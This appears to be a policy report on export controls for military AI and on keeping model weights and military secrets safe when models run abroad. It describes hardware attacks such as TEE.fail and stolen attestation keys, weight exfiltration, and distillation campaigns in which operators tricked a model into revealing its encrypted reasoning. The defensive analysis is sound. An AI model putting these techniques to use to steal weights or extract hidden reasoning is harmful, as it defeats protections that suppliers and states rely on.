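| A tool that predicts vehicle repairs or analyses satellite images | Usually EAR | Civil customers buy the same tool |
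| A general language model fine-tuned on the performance data of an American missile | ITAR | The data are technical data, and the weights may reveal them |
| A model that selects targets for an armed drone | ITAR | It is part of a weapon |

A fine-tuned model can fall under the ITAR even if it started from a public model, because the exemption for public information does not cover the secret data added later. A ministry could instead leave the weights unchanged and let the model look up the weapons documents when a question needs them. The documents would stay under the ITAR, but the weights should remain a commercial product. When it is unclear whether the ITAR applies, a company can ask the State Department for a formal ruling.

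On 1 October 2026 the State Department proposed to narrow the ITAR. National Law Review's *Proposed Rule on Broad Revisions to ITAR and its U.S. Munitions List* (2026) explains that a component outside the ITAR in the first year after its development would no longer fall under them merely because someone used it, without substantive modification, in a weapon. This change would probably benefit a general language model installed unmodified in a command vehicle, but probably not a fine-tuned one. The draft would also release items whose owners have permanently removed every military characteristic. Such removal is easy to check on a vehicle, but developers have no reliable way to show that a model has lost what it learned. Comments closed on 30 November, and the existing rules apply until the department adopts new ones.

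Both regimes contain the "deemed export" rule that kept Anthropic's foreign staff from accessing its models in June. With military AI, giving a foreign colleague access to a code repository can trigger the rule, as can a debugging session or a video call about a system's design. The rule applies to colleagues on work visas but not to permanent residents. The ITAR's rule on defence services goes further, since an American engineer who advises a foreign army on tuning a targeting model may need approval even without sharing any files.

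Under both regimes, sending unclassified technical data abroad is not an export if the data has strong end-to-end encryption and is not sent to or stored in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Giving a foreigner the key needs authorisation. Regulators wrote this exception for files in transit and in storage. It does not obviously cover a model that a foreign army is running, because the model has to be readable inside the processor.

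### An American part in a foreign weapon

Sending an item that is subject to American rules from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and it can need the same approval as a shipment from the United States. The two regimes differ over foreign products that contain an American part. The EAR usually covers such a product only if the part makes up more than 25 per cent of its value, or 10 per cent for a few heavily sanctioned destinations. Advanced AI chips are an exception. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a foreign-made chip covered by the American rules stays covered after someone builds it into a foreign server.

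Under the US International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), a weapon that contains even one controlled part needs US approval for every re-export, however little the part is worth. In 2018 Florence Parly, then the French defence minister, told parliament that the United States could block the sale of Scalp cruise missiles to Egypt because they contained American components. European arms makers advertise products as "ITAR-free" for this reason.

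The American component of an AI system can be a processor, a closed base model, a set of recordings from an American sensor, or the advice of an American engineer. An American chip used only during training would also have counted if the United States had enforced a rule it issued in January 2025.

### The control on weights that nobody enforced

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It created the first American export control on model weights, under the code 4E091 on the Commerce Control List. The control covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations (additions and multiplications), including those used in later fine-tuning.

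The rule did not control published weights. It also exempted closed models that a company had made from published weights, provided that the extra training stayed within 10^25 operations or 10 per cent of the training total, whichever was higher. If the published model had taken 2 × 10^26 operations, a company could add roughly 2 × 10^25 and keep the result private without bringing it under the control. Closed models trained with less computing than the largest published model were exempt too, so the control would have loosened as open models grew. Mondaq reports that BIS knew of no model that met the criteria when it issued the rule.

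The rule sorted countries into three groups, mainly to ration chips. Eighteen close partners (nineteen in summaries that include the United States) could buy them with few restrictions. About 25 countries under American arms embargoes, China above all, could buy almost none. Everyone else, including Poland and the United Arab Emirates, could buy up to a limit. Weights needed a licence for every destination, and BIS would have presumed against granting one outside the group of close partners. American export law would also have covered the weights of a sufficiently large closed model that a French company trained on controlled American chips.

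Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before that, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) reports that the administration objected that the rule would stifle American innovation and damage diplomatic relations. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, so it was still there in June 2026, when the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by private letter on other legal grounds.

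### What the November 2026 rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, formally deleted the Diffusion Rule, including 4E091. The new rule deals instead with remote access to chips. Since 2022 Chinese companies have not been able to buy the best American AI chips lawfully, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of such chips as data centres there sold computing to China.

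Anyone who exports or re-exports advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS sets the limit at 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is nearly 16,000 and the limit equals about 750 H100s, the figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) also reports. At full speed, that many chips would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. A Chinese company that stays under the limit at one centre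 cannot train a very large model there in a useful time, but it can still run one for a modest number of customers.

Three features of the rule matter to an ally that has American chips in its own data centres:

- The duty does not end at delivery. If a centre begins selling large amounts of computing to a Chinese company years later, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, and the owner or operator needs a licence.
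- Centres already doing so have 90 days to get one.
- A centre that cannot or will not tell its chip supplier enough about its customers counts as suspect, and the supplier must resolve this before shipping.

Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence now, unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary. BIS exempts computing that a customer uses only to recommend products or content.

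The rule's legal basis is uncertain. Like the June order, it departs from BIS's earlier advice on cloud services. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, which has not become law. Yet BIS now maintains that some of these rentals have been illegal since October 2023. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has statutory authority for every part of the rule, and a data centre that BIS penalises for past rentals would have good grounds to challenge the penalty in court.

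The rule leaves model weights without a category of their own. The Commerce Control List does not require an American company to obtain a licence to deliver a closed general-purpose model to most foreign ministries. The rule also does not restrict foreigners from querying American models over the internet. BIS can still restrict either activity by imposing a licence requirement on an individual company by letter, as it did in June. The repeal has therefore made American policy more permissive but harder for allies to predict, since a published threshold like that of 4E091 would have let a defence ministry know in advance which models needed a licence.

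### The terms the Emirates accepted

The United Arab Emirates has negotiated its own terms under these controls. In May 2025 it agreed with the Trump administration on a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the Commerce Department said that American companies would operate the data centres there. According to the White House's summary at the time, the Emirates promised to fund data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home, bring its national security rules closer to the American ones, and prevent the diversion of American technology. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips to the Emirati group G42, subject to security and reporting requirements.

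In July 2026 BIS gave the Emirates more favourable export terms. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that most shipments of advanced chips there still need a licence, but BIS presumes it will grant one. Shipments to recipients on an approved list need no licence. The November rule left these terms in place, although its restrictions on serving Chinese companies apply in the Emirates as everywhere else.

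So the Emirates gained a dependable supply of chips by giving Washington influence over their security rules, operators and choice of customers, but they can depend on that supply only while the policy lasts. BIS can change a presumption of approval, or the list of approved recipients, without asking Congress, and in November it imposed licence requirements on five other countries with immediate effect.

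### China, the European Union and Britain

China's draft rules do name model weights. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that Chinese exporters may not send abroad, or may send only under licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by a Beijing law firm, counts 23 AI technologies among them, six of which the ministries would ban and seventeen restrict. A licence would be necessary for the weights, source code and other core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

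1. its training took at least 10^26 operations;
2. it has at least two trillion parameters;
3. it ranks in the world's top ten in public evaluations.

The first figure is the same as in the abandoned American rule. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached it by 20 October and that the largest had used about 2 × 10^25 operations. The second test, on parameters, already covers four models, including Kimi K3. Chinese developers are short of chips and often build very large networks that use only a small share of their parameters for each task, so a parameter test covers models that a count of operations would miss. The third test is the hardest to apply, because the draft does not specify whose rankings count, and a model could qualify on usage or training efficiency alone.

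Under the Chinese draft, access over the internet would remain unrestricted, but delivering a covered model for installation on a foreign customer's computers would need a licence. The United States takes nearly the opposite position, with no listed control on weights but remote use already cut off. The Chinese rule would be the more direct obstacle for a foreign army that wants a copy on its own machines. The draft would also ban the export of capable AI agents meant mainly for defence, government or critical infrastructure, and of models trained on what China classes as "core data".

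Open-weight models would get easier treatment. Technology that is already public falls outside the draft, so a ministry that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it. National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) warns that the first release of a new model is not "already public". It would need a licence, which the Chinese ministries say they would grant automatically, though they have not yet said how. A state whose plans depend on the next Chinese open model therefore has less assurance of access than one that is content with the current model.

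Comments closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal on 3 December. One part has been in force since 16 October and requires Chinese companies to register exports of the listed technologies beforehand. Jincheng Tongda & Neal gives the licensing of model weights for use abroad as an example of such an export.

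Neither the EU's list of dual-use goods, which gained entries for quantum and chip technology in 2025, nor Britain's has a category for model weights. A European developer such as Mistral can therefore sell the weights of a general model to most countries without a licence. However, the EU and British military lists cover software specially designed or modified for military equipment, such as a target-recognition model for a missile. Authorities can also require a licence for an unlisted item if the buyer is in a country under an arms embargo and wants it for military use. Each EU member state issues its own licences, so France may approve a sale that Germany would refuse.

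### What allies need besides a licence

An export licence lets a company deliver a product, but it does not by itself let one government share secrets with another. That usually requires a general security agreement, in which each state promises to protect the other's secret material about as strictly as its own, use it only for the agreed purpose, and not pass it to a third state without consent. Addad and colleagues expect AI cooperation between armed forces to need such agreements between two or more states, as well as export licences that may carry strict conditions. They also advise checking any third country's law before and during the work.

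Even with the agreement in place, officials in the state that owns the secrets must approve each release. In the United States, they do so under a National Disclosure Policy that limits what each foreign government may receive. If a model was trained on secret data, they must decide whether its weights are as secret as the data. Addad and colleagues argue that decisions about releasing the model and the data should be consistent. They say a finished model is often worth more to a buyer than the raw data, so data strictly necessary for an exportable model may often be exportable too. This argument suits companies that want to export models, and it works only if someone has first removed unnecessary details, such as mission locations, from the data. A cautious official could use the same principle to refuse to release the model because the data are secret.

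The buyer also has to promise how it will use the product. For the most sensitive American equipment, the exporter, the foreign recipient and the foreign end user sign a certificate against unauthorised transfer, form DSP-83. American officials then inspect some deliveries on site. They can count missiles by serial number, but a ministry could copy a file of weights without leaving anything for an inspector to find. Addad and colleagues suggest watermarks, which are hidden signatures in a model, and signed logs of its training. A watermark can identify a leaked copy once somebody has found it, but it cannot prove that no other copies exist.

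Since September 2024 an ITAR exemption under AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, has let approved companies and government bodies in the three countries exchange most defence articles, technical data and services without individual licences. Technologies on an excluded list still need them. Washington granted the exemption only after judging Australian and British export controls comparable to its own, and Australia tightened its law beforehand. An American company could therefore send a targeting model to an approved British firm without a licence, if the model is not on the excluded list. The British firm would need American approval to pass it on to a Gulf customer, or even a French one. Any secret data in the model would remain subject to the usual rules on release and to markings that limit who may see it.

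### A French model for a Gulf army

Suppose a French company builds a model that recognises armoured vehicles in thermal images and wants to sell it to the Emirati army. French law forbids arms exports unless the government authorises them, and the prime minister decides after an interministerial commission gives its opinion. If the French army's recordings helped to train the model, the government must also agree to their use. Addad and colleagues propose training a separate export version on an approved subset of the data. The Emirati army would sign an end-use undertaking, and the two states would need a security agreement if the package included anything secret.

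The sale may also need American approval, depending on the American component. A cheap commercial processor below the thresholds for advanced chips will probably not bring the system under American law, since it makes up a small share of the price. With an advanced AI chip, the sale may need a BIS licence, though the Emirates' terms make approval likely. An infrared detector on the US Munitions List would bring the whole system under the ITAR, and the company would need the State Department's consent to this sale and to any later transfer. If the component is a closed American language model that turns detections into written reports, no listed control on weights would apply, but BIS could later restrict the model by letter.

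Retraining raises the same questions. The Emirati army will want to adapt the model to desert conditions, and the French company may want some of the new images for its own version, in which case the Emirates must authorise their export to France. If an American engineer on the French team helps with the retraining, the work may count as a defence service even though the company is French. To lend the improved model to a partner during a joint operation, the Emirates needs permission from Paris and, if the model contains a part controlled under the ITAR, from Washington too.

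A French manufacturer can escape American control over a detector by redesigning its product without that part, which is slow and expensive but possible. American training data are harder to remove. If a model learned from recordings made with a controlled American missile seeker, its weights may still carry information from those recordings after further training. The company may then have to train a new model from scratch without the recordings, which it can do only if it kept track of where every dataset came from.

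## How can a supplier keep model weights secret on another country's computers?

A licence lets a supplier deliver a closed model to a foreign ministry, but it does not stop anyone from copying the weights afterwards. Whoever copies the weights gets the result of the whole training run, so the supplier wants the ministry to be able to run the model without being able to read its weights.

### Who might take the weights

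A third state's spies can attack whichever copy is least protected, which may be the one abroad. Insiders at the supplier or the host already have access. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, warn that the background checks most technology companies use cannot identify an employee whom a foreign intelligence service could blackmail. The recipient itself may want to keep the model after a dispute, remove its refusals, or pass it to domestic industry, and unlike spies, it has the machine in its own building.

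A large model's size can hinder theft, depending on how fast a thief can copy the data out. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Copying it takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, but about 12 days at one megabyte a second. Kimi K3, with its 2.8 trillion parameters, would take roughly 37 minutes or 32 days if stored the same way.

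A supplier can delay the theft of weights by insisting on a slow connection to the outside, because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes groups of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else, though its aim is to keep the chips from joining a large training run. A user who receives 50 tokens (word fragments) a second takes in about 200 bytes a second, so a link of one megabyte a second can serve about 5,000 users at once. A thief who used a tenth of that link to avoid notice would need nearly four months to move one terabyte. The limit does not stop a host who can physically remove the disks.

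In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, published a scale of five security levels for model weights. A developer at each level can probably stop a certain class of attacker:

1. amateurs;
2. professional criminals looking for easy targets;
3. crime syndicates and insiders;
4. the ordinary operations of the most capable state agencies;
5. the top-priority operations of those same agencies.

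RAND's classes of attacker range from one person with up to $1,000 to a thousand experts with up to $1 billion. Two years later, regulators and companies still lack practical ways to check compliance with standards of this kind, Gekker and colleagues report. Commercial testers can imitate attackers of the third class and some of the fourth, but none can fully imitate a major state that has made the theft a priority. A developer that claimed to meet RAND's fifth security level would have no accepted way to prove it. Two of Gekker's group founded Irregular, which sells such tests, so they have an interest in stricter ones, though the gap they describe also limits what their own company can promise.

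For a model sent abroad, the host's security matters as much as the supplier's. A supplier could meet the fourth level at home and still lose the weights if the ministry hosting them cannot keep out a criminal gang.

### Running the model in protected hardware

The usual answer is confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is working on it as well as in storage and in transit. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. Gekker and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each endorsed the approach for their most capable models, and that it would let suppliers of closed models run them on hardware they do not own. A delivery to a foreign ministry would go roughly as follows:

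1. The supplier encrypts the weights and sends the file. Without the key it is useless, so it can sit on the ministry's disks.
2. The ministry's server starts a "confidential virtual machine", a sealed computer inside the computer. The processor encrypts its memory with keys that the server's own operating software never holds, and computes a fingerprint of the code it has loaded.
3. The AI chips start in a confidential mode, and the hardware encrypts the traffic between them and the processor.
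4. The processor and the AI chips each sign a report on their own state. This is attestation.
5. The key holder checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and compares the fingerprint with that of the code it approved. If they match, it sends the key through an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected area.
6. The approved code decrypts the weights and runs the model. Questions arrive and answers leave in encrypted form.

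The fingerprint matters as much as the encryption. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one chipmaker's version of the technique, points out that the hardware protects the environment but not the program running in it. If the ministry could load its own program that wrote the decrypted weights to disk, the sealed memory would not keep them secret.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists the weights, prompts, answers and intermediate results as covered by confidential computing on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. According to *C8s* (2026), which describes a design for whole clusters, the AI chip must work with a processor that has its own protections, and the cluster's key service checks the reports from both together.

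Confidential computing slows a model only slightly, at least on one chip. Zhu, Yin and colleagues tested Nvidia's older H100 in 2024 and found that it ran less than 7 per cent slower for typical questions to a language model, and almost no slower for larger models and longer texts. Most of the slowdown came from encrypting data moving between the processor and the AI chip, and a model that is already loaded moves little data for each answer. But a frontier model runs on dozens of chips, so the hardware also has to encrypt the traffic between them.

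Technical accounts disagree about whether the AI chip's own memory is encrypted. According to *C8s*, Nvidia's confidential mode extends memory encryption to it. According to *CloakLM* (2026), the weights are stored there unencrypted, and the chip only controls which programs may read them. *CloakLM* is more convincing because it gives an engineering reason: the chip reads the weights for every word fragment it produces, and decrypting them each time would slow it down too much. Reading the AI chip's memory directly would probably be harder than tapping the main processor's memory, which sits on separate modules that anyone can unplug.

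### When the host is the attacker

In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on the processors that this scheme depends on. The attacker needs physical access to the server to place a device between the processor and its memory and record the traffic (SecurityWeek). The equipment costs under $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025). The researchers recovered secret keys from Intel's and AMD's current protections, including, in some cases, the attestation keys of fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy.

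A stolen attestation key does more damage than a leak from one machine. An attacker can use it to sign a false report that a server is running approved code in protected memory. The supplier would check the signature, find it valid and send the key that decrypts the weights. Researchers have also used stolen keys to defeat Nvidia's protections and run AI workloads without them.

Two related attacks from 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on older servers. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to a shared weakness. The processors always encrypt the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text, so an observer can learn from the repetition. An earlier Intel design for consumer machines resisted such attacks because its encryption varied with every write. Chipmakers therefore know of a remedy, but they would have to build it into new processors because software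 updates cannot change encryption circuits.

The manufacturers do not regard this as a fault they need to repair. AMD plans no mitigation because it considers physical attacks out of scope (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025), and Intel (2025) takes the same position. This is reasonable for the customers they had in mind. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud company fears a hacker or a dishonest administrator. It has less reason to fear the company itself, which would ruin its business by opening up servers to steal from its clients. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in closely guarded data centres are harder to attack in this way.

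That reassurance disappears when the host is a foreign government, because the party the supplier is worried about controls the guards, cameras and technicians. *AMD SEV-SNP* states that the design trusts whoever physically hosts the machine to refrain from such attacks, even though it does not trust the same company's software. A defence ministry has laboratories, time and perhaps a motive, and it does not risk losing customers. If it succeeded on one machine in a closed room, the supplier might never find out. In 2024, a year before TEE.fail, Scher and Thiergart cautioned that existing AI chips might not withstand attacks by well-resourced states.

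Suppliers can reduce the risk by controlling physical access to the servers as well as securing the chips. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical measures, such as inspections and security cameras, can often substitute for technology that is not ready. A supplier could ship sealed servers, keep its own staff beside them, or place them on a base run by the producer state. Each measure reduces the host country's control over the installation, and few armed forces would allow a foreign company's cameras in a room that handles secret data. Between close allies, the treaty and the relationship may be a better safeguard, since a ministry caught stealing one model would find it hard to buy the next.

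### Computing on weights that nobody can read

Some cryptographic methods do not require trust in a chipmaker or a locked room. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers and get an encrypted result that only the key holder can read. Multi-party computation splits each number into random-looking pieces held by different computers. A weight of 7 might become 12 on one machine and −5 on another. Each machine can add its own pieces together without help, but the machines have to exchange messages to multiply two hidden numbers.

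Multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption are far slower than protected hardware. In 2023 Dong and colleagues presented PUMA, a multi-party computation system that took about five minutes to produce one token from a model with seven billion parameters. An unprotected AI chip produces dozens of tokens a second from such a model, so PUMA was roughly ten thousand times slower. In 2024 Moon and colleagues ran BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million parameters, under homomorphic encryption on one AI chip, and it took about ten minutes to process a single short text. Addad and colleagues write that recent advances have made homomorphic encryption more useful for AI, but they still consider it best suited to small, simple models. That might include a classifier for sonar signals but would not include a general language model.

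Besides being slow, computing on encrypted weights would make the recipient depend on the supplier for every answer. Homomorphic encryption usually protects a customer's question from the company that owns the model, and the weights never leave the company. To protect the weights instead, the supplier would encrypt them and let the recipient compute on them. The answer would come out encrypted under the supplier's key, so the recipient would have to send it back for decryption. The recipient could hide the answer from the supplier by adding a random number first and subtracting it afterwards. But a dishonest recipient could disguise the encrypted weights in the same way and have them decrypted piece by piece, so the supplier would also need proof that each request was a genuine answer. Multi-party computation between supplier and recipient likewise needs a constant connection. Neither method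 would work on an air-gapped network, and both would let the supplier stop the model by not replying.

Obfuscation takes fewer resources and scrambles a model's structure or its layout in memory, so that a copied file is hard to use. *CloakLM* applies this to the memory of AI chips. Addad and colleagues rate obfuscation's protection as moderate and weaker than that of the other methods. The recipient's machine must also hold the software that undoes the scrambling, so a capable state could eventually work out how to reverse it. Because obfuscation can slow down a thief who takes a snapshot of memory, it combines well with protected hardware.

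### Secure weight modules

Gekker and colleagues propose a secure weight module, a dedicated device that would store the weights and do all the computing inside a tamper-resistant case. Banks already keep cryptographic keys in similar sealed devices, but those contain fairly simple chips, and a weight module would need the equivalent of a full AI processor. The module would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions. The weights would go into a part of memory that the maker can write only once, with fixed pathways to a separate area for questions and answers. If the case detected an intrusion, the module would erase its secrets.

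Today's protected servers depend on dozens of components, any one of which can expose the weights if it fails. A module with few functions would give attackers less to exploit, and engineers might be able to prove mathematically that parts of it behave as intended. Its proponents want it to slow the model by less than 10 per cent. They expect a finished module to be several years away, and report estimates from leading firms of 18 months to four years for the tamper-resistance work alone. Existing standards for tamper resistance were not written to address attacks by major states.

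Scher and Thiergart describe a possible intermediate step, a secure processor fitted beside an existing AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. In 2024 they thought that one version could be designed and tested in under two years and then added to chips already in use. In army use, a rough journey, a power fault or an enemy agent might trigger the destruction. The supplier would have to deliver spares and protect another copy of the weights on each one.

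A recipient may also dislike the module, because the better it hides the weights from a thief, the less the recipient can examine them for hidden behaviour. The recipient would have to rely on testing the model's answers and on signatures that identify the model file.

### Copying a model through its answers

None of these protections covers the model's answers. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Companies do this legitimately to make small, cheap versions of their own models. A competitor that does it without permission can acquire many of the original's abilities at much lower cost, though it doesn't get the original weights or an exact copy. Gekker and colleagues regard the problem as unsolved even for secure weight modules.

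Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic identified the companies through IP addresses, the details attached to requests and, in Moonshot's case, matches with the public profiles of senior staff.

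OpenAI also reported a distillation attack on its model in September. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, the operators tricked the model into writing out its intermediate reasoning steps, which OpenAI encrypts to hide from users. OpenAI first noticed the operators on 1 July and shut the operation down on 28 July, by which time the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. It linked a core group to Moonshot but published no technical evidence for this.

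The American government has gone further. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and judged that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. (CISA is the government's civilian cyber-defence agency.) The advisory describes distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. It also claims that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was available for only a few days before the June order and again from the end of that month, and Moonshot presented K3 in July. MiniMax's speed suggests that this is possible, but Moonshot could have used the data only late in K3's training.

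China rejects the accusations and has threatened countermeasures, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Moonshot has denied developing its models in this way. The accusers have interests too. Anthropic, for example, uses distillation to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported. The details in its February account make it hard to doubt that answers were copied on a large scale. It is much less certain how much of the Chinese models' quality comes from this copying, because nobody outside those companies has seen their training data.

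Limits on each account's use do little to stop such campaigns, because they spread their requests across many accounts. Anthropic's figures work out to fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. On 24 and 25 July OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each. One reseller of access ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying requests with those of ordinary customers. To detect this, a supplier has to compare accounts and look for thousands of near-identical prompts aimed at one narrow ability.

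Filtering what the model reveals works better. In October Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that harvested data had fallen by about 90 to 99 per cent. The main measure was a set of safeguards around Claude's reasoning, and The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that they wrongly flag fewer than one case in a thousand. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover hidden reasoning from an earlier prompt. They succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra.

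Both results concern hidden reasoning, and the ordinary answers remain available to every paying user. Anthropic's figure covers only the copying it detects. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign buyers have also acquired records of legitimate users' conversations from third parties. A defence at one company may send copiers to another. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that Anthropic's tighter controls pushed DeepSeek and Moonshot towards OpenAI.

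The agencies advise American companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the copied data is worth less. This should worry allied users, because the warning signs listed include new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and traffic on the scale of a large enterprise. A foreign defence staff that moved its planning onto an American service in a crisis would fit that description. If the supplier's filter wrongly flagged the staff's account, the staff would receive slightly worse answers without being told.

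These defences mostly disappear when the model runs on the recipient's own network. The supplier sees neither the questions nor the accounts, as with Claude on the Pentagon's systems, so it cannot spot suspicious patterns of use. A ministry could run millions of prompts to train a small model for a drone while the encrypted weights stayed safe. The supplier can build some limits into the installed software, such as hiding the reasoning or capping the number of answers a day. Gekker and colleagues also suggest adding calibrated noise to a model's outputs. An army that depends on the answers is unlikely to accept noise, and a daily cap could stop the model when the army most needs it. The supplier's remaining protection is a contract that defines which models the recipient may train on the answers.

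### Who holds the key

Gekker and colleagues observe that the hardware vendor manages the keys by default in today's protected hardware, and that the choice of who holds them has large policy implications. When a model runs abroad, that choice determines who can copy it or stop it from running.

| Who can release the key | Can the supplier stop the model? | Can the recipient copy the weights? | Can the model run without contact with the supplier? |
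|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier | Yes, at the next restart or when its permission expires | Only by breaking the hardware | Until then |
| The recipient | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supplier and recipient together | Yes, as above | Only by breaking the hardware | Until then |
| Any two of supplier, recipient and a third party | Only if the third party also refuses | Only with the third party's help or by breaking the hardware | Yes, if the third party is within reach |

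If the supplier holds the key, the recipient's servers must request it each time they start. If the supplier refuses, a model that is already running will continue, because the key is in protected memory, until a power cut or software update restarts the server. The supplier can limit this time by issuing a permission that expires. With a 30-day permission, a shutdown order from the producer state takes full effect within 30 days, but a ship that spends three months at sea without a link loses its model after the first month. A longer permission suits the ship but means a shutdown order can take longer to work, so the two sides can negotiate the number of days.

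This arrangement gives the recipient a reason to attack the hardware. Even a ministry that does not want to steal a model may want a readable copy in case of a shutdown like the one in June 2026, and TEE.fail suggests that the equipment for such an attack would be cheap. The supplier can weaken this motive by making a shutdown less likely or slower, but doing so also reduces its control.

If the recipient holds the key, it can run the model for as long as its computers last. Encryption protects the weights from thieves and foreign spies but not from the recipient, which can decrypt them on any machine. The supplier has to rely on the contract, the end-use certificate and the recipient's own security. That may be an acceptable risk for an old model or one that competitors have already matched. A supplier is unlikely to take that risk with its best model, and the producer state might refuse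 to license the export.

Joint control relies on splitting the key among several parties. One simple method uses a straight line. Suppose the key is 40. The supplier picks a random slope, say 7, and draws a line that starts at 40 and rises by 7 with each step. The points after one, two and three steps are 47, 54 and 61, and each party gets one of them. Any two parties can combine their points to find the line and its starting value, which is the key, but a single point fits a line from any starting value. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing about the key. The protected hardware can combine the shares internally, so no person ever sees the whole key.

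If the supplier and the recipient each hold a share of the decryption key and both shares are needed, the recipient can refuse to start a new version it distrusts, but the supplier can still stop the model by withholding its share. The recipient can avoid this only if a third party also holds a share. If any two of the three shares are enough, the recipient can restart the model with the third party's help after the supplier withdraws, unless the supplier persuades the third party to refuse. The third party might be an allied government or a joint agency of several states, and its server could be on the recipient's secret network so that the model does not need the internet.

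The third party would need written conditions for releasing its share, such as the supplier's bankruptcy, an armed attack on the recipient, or the supplier's failure to respond for a fixed period. It must also be beyond the reach of the producer state's orders, or a single order could bind both it and the supplier. This is hard to achieve for an American model, because giving someone the means to decrypt controlled technology can itself require an export licence. The producer state would have to approve the release conditions when the supplier delivers the model, and so give up in advance part of its power to stop the model.

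Even then, the chipmakers keep some influence. Attestation reports are valid only because Intel, AMD or Nvidia vouches for the keys that sign them, and all three are American companies. If a manufacturer withdrew its certificates for a batch of processors, every key holder that follows the rules would refuse to release its share to them. Firmware updates raise a similar problem because they can change the fingerprint that key holders expect. The parties therefore need to agree beforehand who may approve a new fingerprint, or a routine security patch could accidentally lock the recipient out of the model.

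## How can a military keep its own secrets when it uses or trains a foreign model?

A ministry that uses or trains a foreign model has to keep its secrets from the supplier, from the producer state and often from its own staff who lack the right clearance. Secrets can leak through users' questions and the model's answers, through the logs, fault reports and updates that pass between ministry and supplier, or through the weights of a model trained on secret data.

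### Questions, answers and logs

When an officer uses a commercial model over the internet, encryption protects the question only in transit. The supplier and the cloud company that owns the machines can read it on arrival, unless protected hardware prevents this. An answer can be more sensitive than the question, because a model may combine several harmless documents into one revealing summary. Encryption also does not hide who is asking, or how much, so a headquarters that suddenly sends ten times its usual number of questions at night reveals that something unusual is happening.

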